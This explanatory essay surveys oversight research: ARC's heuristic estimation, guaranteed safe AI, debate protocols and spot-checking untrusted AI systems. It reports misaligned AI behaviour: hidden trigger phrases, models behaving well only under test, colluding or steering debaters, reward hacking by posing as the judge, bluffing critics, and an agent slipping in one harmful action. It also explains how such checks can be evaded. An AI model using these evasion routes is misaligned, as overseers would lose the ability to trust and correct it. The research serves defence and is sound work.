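The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the project, concluded that proofs won't work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* explains that this is because a lack of structure is very hard to prove. For instance, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, though there is no known reason why this would be false.

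AI systems that write proofs well may not help much here. Claude could fill in 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem because the theorem has a proof. If no proof of manageable length gives a useful bound for a large network, a better prover can't find one.

### Heuristic arguments

ARC's alternative is to estimate instead of proving. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from an assumption that mathematicians often make informally. They assume that the average of the product of two quantities X and Y is the product of their averages, or E[XY] = E[X]E[Y], unless there is a reason to think X and Y are related. For two events, this means multiplying their probabilities to estimate the chance that both occur. An estimate based on such assumptions is called a heuristic argument, and anyone can revise it by pointing out a connection it left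 out.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a detector that classifies a model's output as catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each of which holds for one output in a million. If the conditions are independent, all three hold with probability 10⁻¹⁸. Someone could estimate the three probabilities from about three million samples, while observing a catastrophe directly would take around 10¹⁸ samples.

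But suppose all three conditions hold whenever the input contains a certain phrase, which appears in one input in a million. The true probability of a catastrophe is then one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. The estimate can take the phrase into account once somebody points it out, but until then it is badly wrong and nothing signals the mistake. A developer who wanted to hide dangerous behaviour could plant such a phrase. A proof is safer here, because a valid proof can't establish an upper bound below the true probability, however well hidden the phrase is.

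Heuristic arguments do much better than proofs when errors are unrelated. ARC made one for the network that finds the largest of four numbers. It roughly followed the proof that tests simplified inputs, but approximated the errors instead of assuming the worst case. Its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the bounds Gross and colleagues had proved.

### An explanation that no person reads

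Gross and colleagues had to understand their network before they could design short proofs. Their understanding shortened the proofs only through the mathematics they wrote down, and a computer can use mathematics that no person has read. ARC has built its research programme on this possibility. It expects the structure of a large network to be far too complicated for anyone to understand fully, so it wants one algorithm to find an explanation in a formal language and another to use it. The explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people.

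The Alignment Research Center's earlier post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* considers a language model with 175 billion parameters. An explanation of the same size would be useless to a human reader, but a computer might be able to search for one while training the model. The post argues that finding any explanation at all is probably much easier than finding one that people can understand.

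If nobody reads the explanation, people need another way to tell whether it leaves something out. ARC proposes surprise accounting, which measures surprise in bits. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit. You add the surprise of the coincidences that the explanation relies on to the surprise that remains once you have the explanation, and a lower total means a better explanation.

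ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. Its top and bottom halves each use all eight inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

| What someone has noticed | Bits in the explanation | Bits of surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
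| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half also matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, 256 TRUEs are as surprising as 256 heads in a row. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of its four input combinations, so knowing that the final gate is an OR reduces the surprise of each TRUE to log₂(4/3), or about 0.415, bits. Describing the pattern of NOT gates takes 15 more bits and barely reduces the surprise on its own. Describing the pattern of ANDs and ORs takes another 7. Together, the two patterns imply that the bottom half always gives the opposite of the top half, so one of them is always TRUE and the final OR's output is no longer surprising.

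In this case the best explanation is also a proof, but surprise accounting doesn't require a proof, and no one has to read the explanation to count its bits. ARC compares the total with the number of bits of selection that went into producing the behaviour, for example through training. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. If the total is much larger, the explanation is probably incomplete.

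The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has explained trained networks only at a tiny scale. *AlgZoo* describes networks that ARC trained on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. For lists of two numbers, a network with 10 parameters makes about one mistake in 13,000 tries. ARC explained this error rate with about 40 bits of surprise, which plausibly matches what training put in. The largest network ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC also put substantial effort into a network with 432 parameters, which handles lists of ten numbers with 95.3 per cent accuracy. It found what several of the neurons do, but couldn't use this to estimate the network's accuracy well.

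### Estimating rare outputs

Heuristic arguments would be most useful for behaviour too rare to show up in tests. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 100 million requests, a test with a million requests will probably miss it, but a service with a billion daily requests will produce about ten such answers a day.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested ways to estimate how often language models with one, two and four layers would choose a particular word fragment as their next output. They drew random inputs of eight kinds, such as strings of English words or snippets of Python code. They picked word fragments with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they had measured by running each model more than four billion times. Each method could use only as much computation as 65,536 runs, so ordinary sampling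 would almost always have estimated zero.

One group of methods searches for inputs that produce the rare output and then corrects for having favoured them. Another method splits the model's final activations for each input into two parts, then combines every first part with every second part as if the two were independent. This turns 65,536 real inputs into over four billion artificial cases. Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and the search methods did better overall. ARC stayed interested in methods like the second because a search works only if it finds an input that triggers the behaviour, and it may not find one if the behaviour is well hidden.

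*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) later confirmed this weakness, reporting that for the rarest outputs the searches often find no triggering input and return zero. The independence method avoids this but tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's method works in stages. It estimates how often the activations get a little closer to the rare event, then how often those cases get closer still, and multiplies the results. If overestimates and underestimates count equally, this method was more accurate than the independence method on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as accurate on the two-layer model. If underestimates count as much worse, the independence method can score better.

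An overseer who fears a catastrophe would usually rather have an estimate that is too high than one that is too low. But the independence method's tendency to overestimate was measured on three small models and random text. If a hidden phrase triggered the catastrophe, the assumption of independence could make the estimate far too low.

### As accurate as sampling

In 2025 ARC adopted a more definite goal, called the matching sampling principle. ARC conjectures that for every kind of network there is an estimation method that, given a suitable explanation of the network, is at least as accurate as random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. The method also has to be "mechanistic", a term ARC hasn't fully defined. Roughly, its estimates can't rely on the assumption that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. If a network gives the right answer on 100 random inputs,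 random sampling leads to the estimate that the network is nearly always right. A mechanistic estimate can include those 100 answers, but it can't support a conclusion about other inputs unless the network's structure justifies one. This difference matters for a model that behaves well only while people are testing it.

By May 2026 ARC had a method that beat sampling on one class of networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes the method for multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of network in which every neuron in a layer feeds every neuron in the next. A typical neuron outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If the input follows a standard bell curve, a short calculation gives the average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, while the average of 100 random samples would typically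 be off by about 0.06. The method does this kind of calculation for whole layers. It tracks averages, variances, correlations and some more complicated statistics from layer to layer, without running the network on any inputs.

For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions of the method were more accurate than sampling with the same number of operations, over a ten-million-fold range of operation counts. In some cases they matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth as many operations. They did especially well on rare events. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method sometimes came within 30 per cent of probabilities 100 times too small for sampling to detect with similar computation. Comparing operation counts somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because it often took longer to run than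 sampling.

These networks were untrained, with random parameters. Wu and colleagues proved that, under some conditions, the method beats sampling when the layers are wide enough. But the theorem bounds the average error over random choices of the parameters, so it gives no guarantee for a particular network whose parameters somebody chose, or for a trained network. For trained networks, ARC expects the method to need "advice", collected step by step during training, about which statistics to track.

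In ARC's main proposals, the estimation method doesn't check whether the advice it receives is true. ARC argues that it needn't, because the algorithm that writes the advice will have had access to the whole training process. Checking the advice might make the method slower by a factor as large as the number of parameters. Without that check, false advice could lead to a false estimate, so the method isn't sound in the way a proof checker is. An overseer would have to trust both the algorithm that writes the advice and the record of training, and couldn't simply accept advice from the AI system under examination.

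One reason to watch training instead of analysing the finished network is that the network could be scrambled. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing more in practice than running it would. Studying the parameters of a network scrambled this way would be hopeless. The same post says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to find structure and turn it into advice.

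In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director says good explanations of neural networks very likely exist, but he gives less than even odds that finding them is about as easy as training the networks. He sees about a 10 per cent chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes ARC's researchers redundant.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes keeping the guarantee and extending it to safety. The guarantee would be quantitative and have three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier ideally proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or else bounds or estimates the probability that it doesn't. For an AI system that controls a lift, the world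 model would describe the motor, the doors and the power supply, and the specification would require the doors to stay shut between floors.

They think tests alone can't provide enough confidence. For instance, OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT before its release, but users still found ways around its safety precautions within a day.

David Dalrymple has also argued that formal verification avoids a limit on human understanding. He argues that a useful network always contains more than a person can understand, so someone who inspects it for dangers sees mainly the parts that happen to be readable. A model checker, a program that tests whether a property holds for everything a system could do, works on the whole network, so any property it proves is true of the actual network, including the parts nobody can interpret. People would have to understand the checker but not the proof. Dalrymple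 would also require them to fully understand the world model, but not the part of the system that chooses actions.

This is right about what a proof would provide, but it may not be possible to get one for a large network. Dalrymple himself calls the feasibility of model checking a hypothesis. The evidence from small networks is discouraging. Gross and colleagues studied a single-layer network on a task a child could do, and the proofs that took less computation still left almost a third of the accuracy unproven. Most other work on verifying networks proves only local properties, such as that small changes to one particular input don't change the answer.

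Verification is more plausible for parts of a system than for the whole. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety as a priority and suggests turning some of what a network has learned into ordinary code that people can verify. It compares this to a physicist who could write a program for steering a rocket but not for how she recognizes her mother's face. If a network did both tasks, an overseer could have a guarantee for the steering but would need some other check on the face recognition.

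Harm is difficult to specify even if the verifier works. Dalrymple and colleagues want to require that a system never take an action that may plausibly cause harm to a person, but they concede that neither "harm" nor "cause" is easy to define formally. They suggest using several specifications at once, or learning them. But a learned specification may be as hard to inspect as the network it is meant to constrain.

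The world model is just as hard to build, because it has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Engineers can build a reasonably good one for a lift. For an agent that writes emails, the model would have to predict what people do after reading them. A valid proof based on a poor prediction could still leave people unprotected.

Dalrymple led a programme on these ideas, Safeguarded AI, at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). One part was to develop a general-purpose method for building AI systems with such guarantees, but ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists that part as cancelled in a "strategic pivot". ARIA attributes the change to the rapid advance of AI capabilities, not to a finding that the method couldn't work. In an interview with ARIA (2025), Dalrymple said the programme would build a broader set of mathematical tools, including tools for verifying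 software and hardware. ARIA now plans to apply them to cybersecurity, where people can often state exactly what a program must never do.

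## Judging a billion-step debate from 33 bits

Debate is a way to check claims that nobody can turn into an exact specification, such as the claim that a research report is sound. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018. Two AI models argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge, a person or a smaller model, decides which wins. Developers can train both models to win. They hope lies are harder to defend than to expose, which would make telling the truth the best way to win.

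*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from programming. One model, the author, writes a large change to a program, and another, the critic, looks for faults in it. The critic claims that a certain function returns the wrong value, and the author defends it by going through the function step by step. The critic then disputes one step, a call to a software library, claiming that the library behaves differently. The author cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company runs another version. A person can quickly look up the version without reading the rest of the code.

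In the theory of debate, the person is an oracle, a source of answers that a protocol can question without seeing how the answers are produced. A person can say whether a message is rude even if nobody can write down the rule she follows. The clinic that couldn't turn "do not share private data" into a precise rule could ask a person whether a particular message identifies a patient. Asking a person only helps if the debate can reduce a huge question to a few small ones.

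### Checking one gate out of a billion

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out the smallest number of bits (zeros and ones) a judge has to read to be sure of the right verdict on a yes-or-no question, provided the honest debater plays well. This number is the question's debate query complexity. The judge may read bits of the debate or of the original input, and the debate can be as long as the debaters like.

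Their main tool is cross-examination. Any yes-or-no computation can be written as a circuit, a network of gates that each turn two bits into one. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is. The last gate outputs the answer. Suppose one debater, Alice, says the answer is 0, and the other, Bob, says it is 1.

1. Alice writes down a value for every gate in the circuit.
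2. Bob points to one gate whose value, he says, doesn't follow from the values Alice gave for its two inputs. If Alice wrote 1 for the last gate, he can simply point to that.
3. The judge reads which gate Bob chose, then reads the gate's value and its two inputs. If Bob is right about the gate, he wins. Otherwise Alice wins.

Suppose Alice claims that a circuit with three gates outputs 0. Gate 1 is the AND of 1 and 0, gate 2 is the AND of 1 and 1, and gate 3 is the OR of gates 1 and 2. The correct values are 0, 1 and 1, so Alice is wrong. If she writes 0, 0 and 0, gate 3 fits its inputs, but gate 2 doesn't, because 1 AND 1 is 1. If she writes 0, 1 and 0 instead, gate 2 is right and gate 3 is wrong. At least one gate must be wrong, because if every gate fitted its inputs, you could work forward from the original input and confirm every value, including the final answer. Bob can therefore always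 find a bad gate when Alice's answer is false, but there is none to find when her answer is true and she writes the correct values.

In a circuit with s gates, it takes log₂ s bits to name one gate and 3 more to check it, so the judge reads log₂ s + 3 bits in total. For a circuit with 2³⁰ gates, or about a billion, she reads 33 bits. Doubling the size of the circuit adds only one bit.

Cross-examination also works on other debates. In an ordinary debate, the judge reads the transcript and works out who won. This is a computation too, so Alice can write down all its steps and Bob can point to a mistake in them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that, for every question debate can efficiently decide, the judge needs to read only O(log n) bits, meaning at most some constant times log n, where n is the length of the input. These questions form the class PSPACE/poly, which is roughly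 everything a computer can work out with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, given some fixed advice for each input length.

The constant makes some difference to how many bits the judge reads. The paper's conclusion gives "around 20 queries" for a million-bit input, since log₂ of a million is about 20, but that is the minimum for any question that depends on the whole input. If the computation needs n³ gates, the judge reads 63 bits, which is still very few.

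### What the judge has to take for granted

After reading the 33 bits, the judge knows who won and whether one gate's value is consistent with its inputs. She doesn't know the other billion or so values, or why the answer is what it is. If the gate is correct, that alone is almost no evidence that the answer is right. She accepts Alice's answer because Bob was trying to find a bad gate and this was the best he could do. If only one gate were bad, she would have about a one in a billion chance of finding it by picking at random. A protocol with only one prover therefore needs some other way to expose errors.

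The judge must also know what kind of gate Bob has pointed to and which two gates feed it. In practice a program would have to look this up in a description of the circuit. The 33 bits include neither the description, which is part of the specification, nor the program, which is part of the trusted base.

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, but Bob needs little here because a computer can go through a billion gates in seconds. Bob must also be willing to report what he finds. If he and Alice secretly cooperate, he can point to a good gate and let a false answer through.

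The judge must also evaluate the gate correctly. That is easy for an AND gate, but suppose each of the billion steps needs human judgement and the judge gets one in a million wrong. Even if Alice is honest and every step is correct, the judge would rule against her at about a thousand steps. A dishonest Bob who knows the judge well enough can point to one of them and win every time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues identify systematic errors in human input as a problem for future protocols.

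### An error that nobody can find

Cross-examination works only if Alice can write out the whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this is often impossible. An AI system may reach its answer by a fairly short computation, but writing that computation out in steps a person can judge would take more steps than the system can produce. The debaters can then follow only one path through the argument. Alice splits her claim into a few subclaims, Bob picks one to dispute, Alice splits that one, and they continue until a person can judge what remains.

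Bob now has to choose well at every split. In 2020 Beth Barnes described a serious difficulty with this, the obfuscated arguments problem, which came up when people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater can split a false claim so that both sides know one part is false, but neither can tell which.

Suppose Alice claims that a number with hundreds of digits is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Bob can run a fast test that shows it isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. Alice argues that the number has no factor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. One of these claims is false, but Bob can't tell which without learning something about where the factor is. No publicly known method finds such factors fast enough, and the widely used RSA encryption system depends on this. If Bob guesses, he has an even chance of choosing the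 half with the factor. After 30 splits, his chance of having guessed right every time is about one in a billion.

Alice's argument has a single false branch at each split, and everything else in it is true. This is the opposite of Freivalds' test, where one wrong entry in a matrix makes at least half of all the possible checks fail.

The judge can't rely on Bob's claim that there must be an error somewhere. A dishonest Bob could say the same about a long, correct argument, and an honest Alice might have no quick way to prove him wrong.

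### Making Alice find the mistake

In prover-estimator debate, Alice still splits her claim into subclaims, but Bob now only estimates how likely each one is to be true, instead of having to say which one is false. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. If she is right, she gains the size of his error, and if she is wrong, she loses that amount.

In the prime number example, suppose Alice splits the range into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that one does, so he gives each of the ten claims a 90 per cent chance of being true. To simplify, suppose the judge can check one interval. Alice picks one and says that 90 per cent is too low. Nine times out of ten the interval has no factor, and she gains 0.1. One time in ten it does, and she loses 0.9. On average she gains nothing, and she does no better by saying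 that 90 per cent is too high. She could gain on average only if she knew something about where the factor was, so she can't win with an error that she can't find herself.

The full protocol has several rounds. In each round, a check compares Bob's estimate for the current claim with his new estimates for its parts. A person decides only the last question. The rewards grow from round to round, so that an honest Alice who catches Bob late still gains overall.

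The drawback of this protection is that a dishonest debater can spread a large error across many subclaims. Suppose Alice makes a true claim that depends on 100 subclaims, all of them true. Bob dishonestly says that exactly one of them is false and that he doesn't know which. He gives each subclaim a 99 per cent chance of being true and the whole claim no chance. His conclusion is completely wrong, but his estimate for each subclaim is off by only one percentage point, so Alice earns almost nothing by correcting one.

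Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. For the claim with 100 necessary parts, ρ is 100. Suppose instead that a drug works if most studies show that it does, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority, so ρ is only 4. Bob would have to be far off about many of the studies to cast doubt on the conclusion, so Alice can catch him.

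The method therefore suits conclusions with plenty of overlapping evidence and works badly for mathematical proofs, which a single false step can invalidate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for the others. If Alice has only an unstable argument, she may lose even though she is right. Some true answers will be rejected this way, but for oversight that is better than accepting false ones.

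The theorem has two further limits. It guarantees that for any dishonest Alice there is a Bob who can hold down her average reward without using much more computation than she does. But the proof constructs this Bob with a learning procedure that needs the correct answers, so nobody can run it, and ordinary training would have to find him instead. The guarantee is also an average over many questions, so it doesn't rule out a wrong verdict on any particular one.

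The first version of the theorem, from 2025, was wrong because its definition of stability didn't work. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, now among the paper's authors, found and corrected the error. A judge who checks only one small claim could not have noticed it.

### A simpler protocol and its price

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, published by Li, Xun and colleagues in October 2026, gives a protocol with a worst-case guarantee for the same stable arguments. Suppose Alice says that a statistical method is justified because two thirds of the published papers on it are correct and support it. If most of the published papers don't meet that description, then neither do at least a quarter of the ones she counts on her side. Bob doesn't need to know which ones are bad. He picks one of her papers at random, which gives him at least a one in four chance of picking a false subclaim, and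 Alice then has to defend that subclaim in the same way. If Alice instead claims the support of 50 papers out of 99, a single bad one would overturn her majority. Bob then objects that her argument is too sensitive, and she loses.

With five levels of argument like this, one debate catches a lie with probability at least 1/4⁵, or one in 1,024. About 3,100 debates would catch it with 95 per cent probability, and a person answers one question at the end of each. If every claim rests on 99 papers, checking the whole argument instead would take about 9.5 billion questions. The guarantee holds for each question, and each debater does best by being honest whatever the other does.

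Asking three thousand questions is far more work than checking one gate. Li and colleagues prove that as long as human judgement is treated as an oracle, any protocol needs on the order of ρᵈ questions, where ρ is the sensitivity of every step of the best available argument and d is the number of levels. A protocol that needs fewer would have to exploit something about how people reach their judgements, or some other structure that the theory leaves out.

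### True evidence that steers the judge

A debate can end with the right verdict and still mislead the judge about something else. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, imagine a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and several facts would prove it. A debater with a hidden aim could choose the facts that suggest neglected maintenance. Everything it says would be true, but the judge may form an opinion about maintenance that nobody has challenged.

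They show how this can work in a protocol where Alice gives a probability at every round and Bob can challenge one that is too far off. Alice shifts each honest estimate slightly up or down, depending on the hidden message she wants to send. If the shift Δ is small enough, she is still about as likely to win as with honest estimates. Over T rounds, the amount her estimates reveal about the message grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until there is nothing left to reveal. She can therefore halve the shift to be less conspicuous and make up for it with four times as many rounds.

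Holland and colleagues propose also letting Bob challenge the average of many recent estimates. Averaging tends to cancel honest errors but not shifts in one direction, so averaging more estimates exposes smaller shifts. This gives the judge more to check, and it addresses only this kind of steering.

These are theorems about information, not measurements of what people come to believe. The problem should also be smaller when the judge reads less, because a judge who sees only 33 bits can't learn more than 33 bits about anything, including the bridge's maintenance. With pages of well-chosen evidence, a judge can learn much more than the verdict requires.

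### Training models to debate

*Debate is efficient with your time* leaves open whether real models can debate this efficiently. In the experiments below, the judges read short debates in full, so the results show whether an opponent helps a weak judge, not whether a judge can decide a billion-step debate.

The most encouraging experiment is from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model earns a reward when another model, the judge, approves of its answers. The model in training often learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, a form of reward hacking. The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They used the correct answers only to measure the results.

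In the ordinary version, Alice wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. Her reward was the share of votes in her favour. In the debate version, the same model also played Bob, who wrote a critique before the judge voted. His reward was the remaining share.

Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert comments in which she posed as the judge or as Bob. These appeared in about 90 per cent of her solutions when training was 30 per cent complete, and in almost all of them by 60 per cent. The judge's evaluations meanwhile shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

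With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy didn't collapse. On fresh problems it peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without him. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap. The two-point gain is modest. Avoiding the collapse matters more, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

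Part of the stability may come from slower learning. The researchers used a learning rate four times lower for debate, and only about half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. But the judge remained reliable even after Alice's accuracy levelled off, which suggests slower learning isn't the whole explanation. The researchers also had only three runs without Bob and four with him.

Bob also learned to exploit the judge. When his critiques had no word limit, they grew long and he soon won on almost every problem, whether or not Alice was right. The researchers had to limit him to 50, 100 or 150 words, and they think debate training leads to judge hacking by default without such restrictions. Kenton and colleagues report that a similar project by Wells and colleagues made solutions more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

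To test a weaker judge, they switched off the judge's hidden reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words. Bob now often bluffed, for example by inventing quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable, and her accuracy came close to what it had been with the normal judge.

Another test bears on the theory's assumption that an honest Bob can show the judge an error. The researchers trained Bob with the correct answers, against an Alice who was no longer being trained. He learned well when he only had to say whether her solutions were right, but improved slowly when he had to convince the judge of the truth. The researchers suspect that the judge was too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to persuade.

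A critic can also help without any special training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming problems or abstract visual puzzles. The stronger model in each pair proposed an answer and also played the critic, who could agree or disagree. The weaker model judged. In three pairs, the critic raised the judge's score for telling right answers from wrong ones by 7 to 16 points, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference.

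In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge did much less checking once it had a critic. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs can't establish a general rule. They also found that further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement over a single critique. That fits cross-examination, where Bob needs only one good objection. However, these tasks were small enough for the judge to see the whole problem and answer.

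### Debates in front of people

Kenton and colleagues note that short debates didn't help human judges answer hard reading questions in early experiments, but later work found that debates helped when strong human debaters took part.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study, with five experiments and 507 people. They chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The share who were right rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single AI adviser argued for a true or a false answer instead, the share went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

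The debate clearly helped, but 57.6 per cent isn't much better than tossing a coin. This was a hard test, because the researchers had arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. A weighted vote among several people did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. For AI judges, the results depended on the model. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though that drop may have been due to chance.

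Rhetorical tricks can also sway people. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and decide which of two suspects was guilty. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to add jargon, length or logical fallacies, or to make a strong first impression. This moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether its suspect was guilty or innocent. There was too little data to show that any one of the four tricks worked.

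The experiment probably overstates the danger. The researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it had swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged from the original debate, so the opponent could not point out the new fallacy or explain the jargon. A live opponent might have reduced the effect, if the judge took the replies into account. Bob's slow progress in Kenton and colleagues' experiment is a reason to test whether a live opponent helps before relying on one.

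## Spot-checking a single AI that has no opponent

A judge in a debate relies on one AI system to expose the other's mistakes. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, point out that this requires two equally capable systems, one of which argues for the truth. An overseer who trusts none of her AI systems has to catch a lie without an honest opponent's help.

Cryptographers solved this problem long ago for ordinary calculations. An untrusted computer can attach a short proof to its result, and anyone can check the proof in much less time than the calculation took. Blockchains already use such proofs. A calculation that consults an oracle, such as a person's judgement, is harder to check because a proof about the calculation can't show what the person would have said.

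### Why no short check works for every claim

Suppose an AI system sorts a million customer messages into complaints and other messages. A person could classify any one message, but not all million. The AI reports that the number of complaints is even. This fact has no practical use, but it is the hardest kind of claim to check, because a single wrong label can make a false report look true.

*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that claims of this kind have no short check if the oracle's answers are as unpredictable as coin tosses. Suppose the number of complaints is really odd, and the overseer can check 1,000 of the messages with the person. The AI picks one message at random and behaves exactly as an honest AI would if the person's answer about that message were the opposite. The number of complaints would then be even, and the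 overseer would be right to accept the report. She can tell the two cases apart only by asking about that message, and her chance of doing so is one in 1,000.

Exchanging many messages with the AI doesn't help the overseer, nor does allowing the AI's argument to be as long as the whole calculation. The theorem also holds if the check only has to stop AI systems with limited computing power. If a result depends on every answer, the overseer has to ask for a sizeable share of the answers herself.

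She can do better only by making a further assumption. In a debate, she assumes the AI has an honest opponent who would point out the mislabelled message. With a single AI, researchers have assumed that the result stays correct despite some wrong answers, that the oracle's answers follow a simple formula, or that the oracle signs its answers.

### Results that survive some wrong answers

Chen and colleagues call a computation robust if its output stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. Suppose the AI reports that more than half of the million messages are complaints, when only 490,000 are. To support that report, it has to mislabel more than 10,000 messages, or over 1 per cent. An overseer can find errors this common by checking a random sample.

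The simplest of their protocols for robust computations has four steps:

1. The AI lists every question in the calculation with the person's supposed answer. It sends the overseer a fingerprint of the list, a short code chosen so that nobody can feasibly make a different list with the same fingerprint.
2. The AI gives an ordinary cryptographic proof that the answers on the list lead to the reported result. This step doesn't involve the person.
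3. The overseer picks entries at random. The AI reveals them and shows that they match the fingerprint, and the person answers the same questions.
4. If any of the person's answers differs from the list, the overseer rejects the report.

As in Freivalds' test, the order matters. If the AI knew which entries the overseer would pick, it could put its false answers elsewhere.

If a fraction e of the answers is wrong, k independent random checks all miss the wrong ones with probability (1 − e)ᵏ. For e = 0.01 and k = 459, this is just under 1 per cent, so 459 checks catch a 1 per cent error rate with about 99 per cent probability. The formula doesn't depend on the length of the list, so 459 checks are enough even for a billion messages. Chen and colleagues' proof uses only 200 checks for this error rate. These miss every wrong answer about 13 per cent of the time, but the overseer can reduce the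 risk by repeating the protocol.

Robustness is harder to achieve when later questions depend on earlier answers. Suppose an AI investigates an accident, and the answer to "Was the brake working?" decides whether it next asks about the driver or the mechanic. One false answer can then change every later question. Chen and colleagues therefore require the result to hold despite the false answers and any changes they cause in later questions. An investigation whose result depends on its first answer fails this test, however many questions the AI asks afterwards.

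### One disastrous act

If only one answer in 1,000 is wrong, the same 459 checks miss every wrong answer with probability 0.999⁴⁵⁹, or about 63 per cent. To restore a 99 per cent chance of catching one, the overseer needs 4,603 checks. Each tenfold drop in the error rate requires about ten times as many checks.

Suppose an AI agent takes a million actions on a company's computers and reports that none of them was harmful, but one sent the company's passwords to a stranger. If the overseer checks 459 different actions, her chance of finding that one is about one in 2,200. She would have to check 990,000 actions to have a 99 per cent chance.

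Passing 459 checks is good evidence that fewer than 1 per cent of the actions were harmful, but among a million actions that could still mean nearly 10,000 harmful ones. That may be enough for work whose value depends on its average quality, such as sorting messages. The checks give almost no protection against an agent that needs only one harmful action to reach its aim and can behave perfectly the rest of the time.

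Chen and colleagues take an example with this problem from earlier work on debate. An overseer has to check a long legal contract in which every passage must be correct. Taken literally, this computation isn't robust, because one bad passage makes the whole contract bad. Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for instance by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. But suppose the contract has 1,000 passages and five people judge each one. To hide one bad passage, the AI has to falsify only three of the 5,000 answers, or 0.06 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent when one person judges each passage. Redundancy protects against scattered human slips but not against a dishonest AI that concentrates its false answers on one passage. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic tasks are robust enough.

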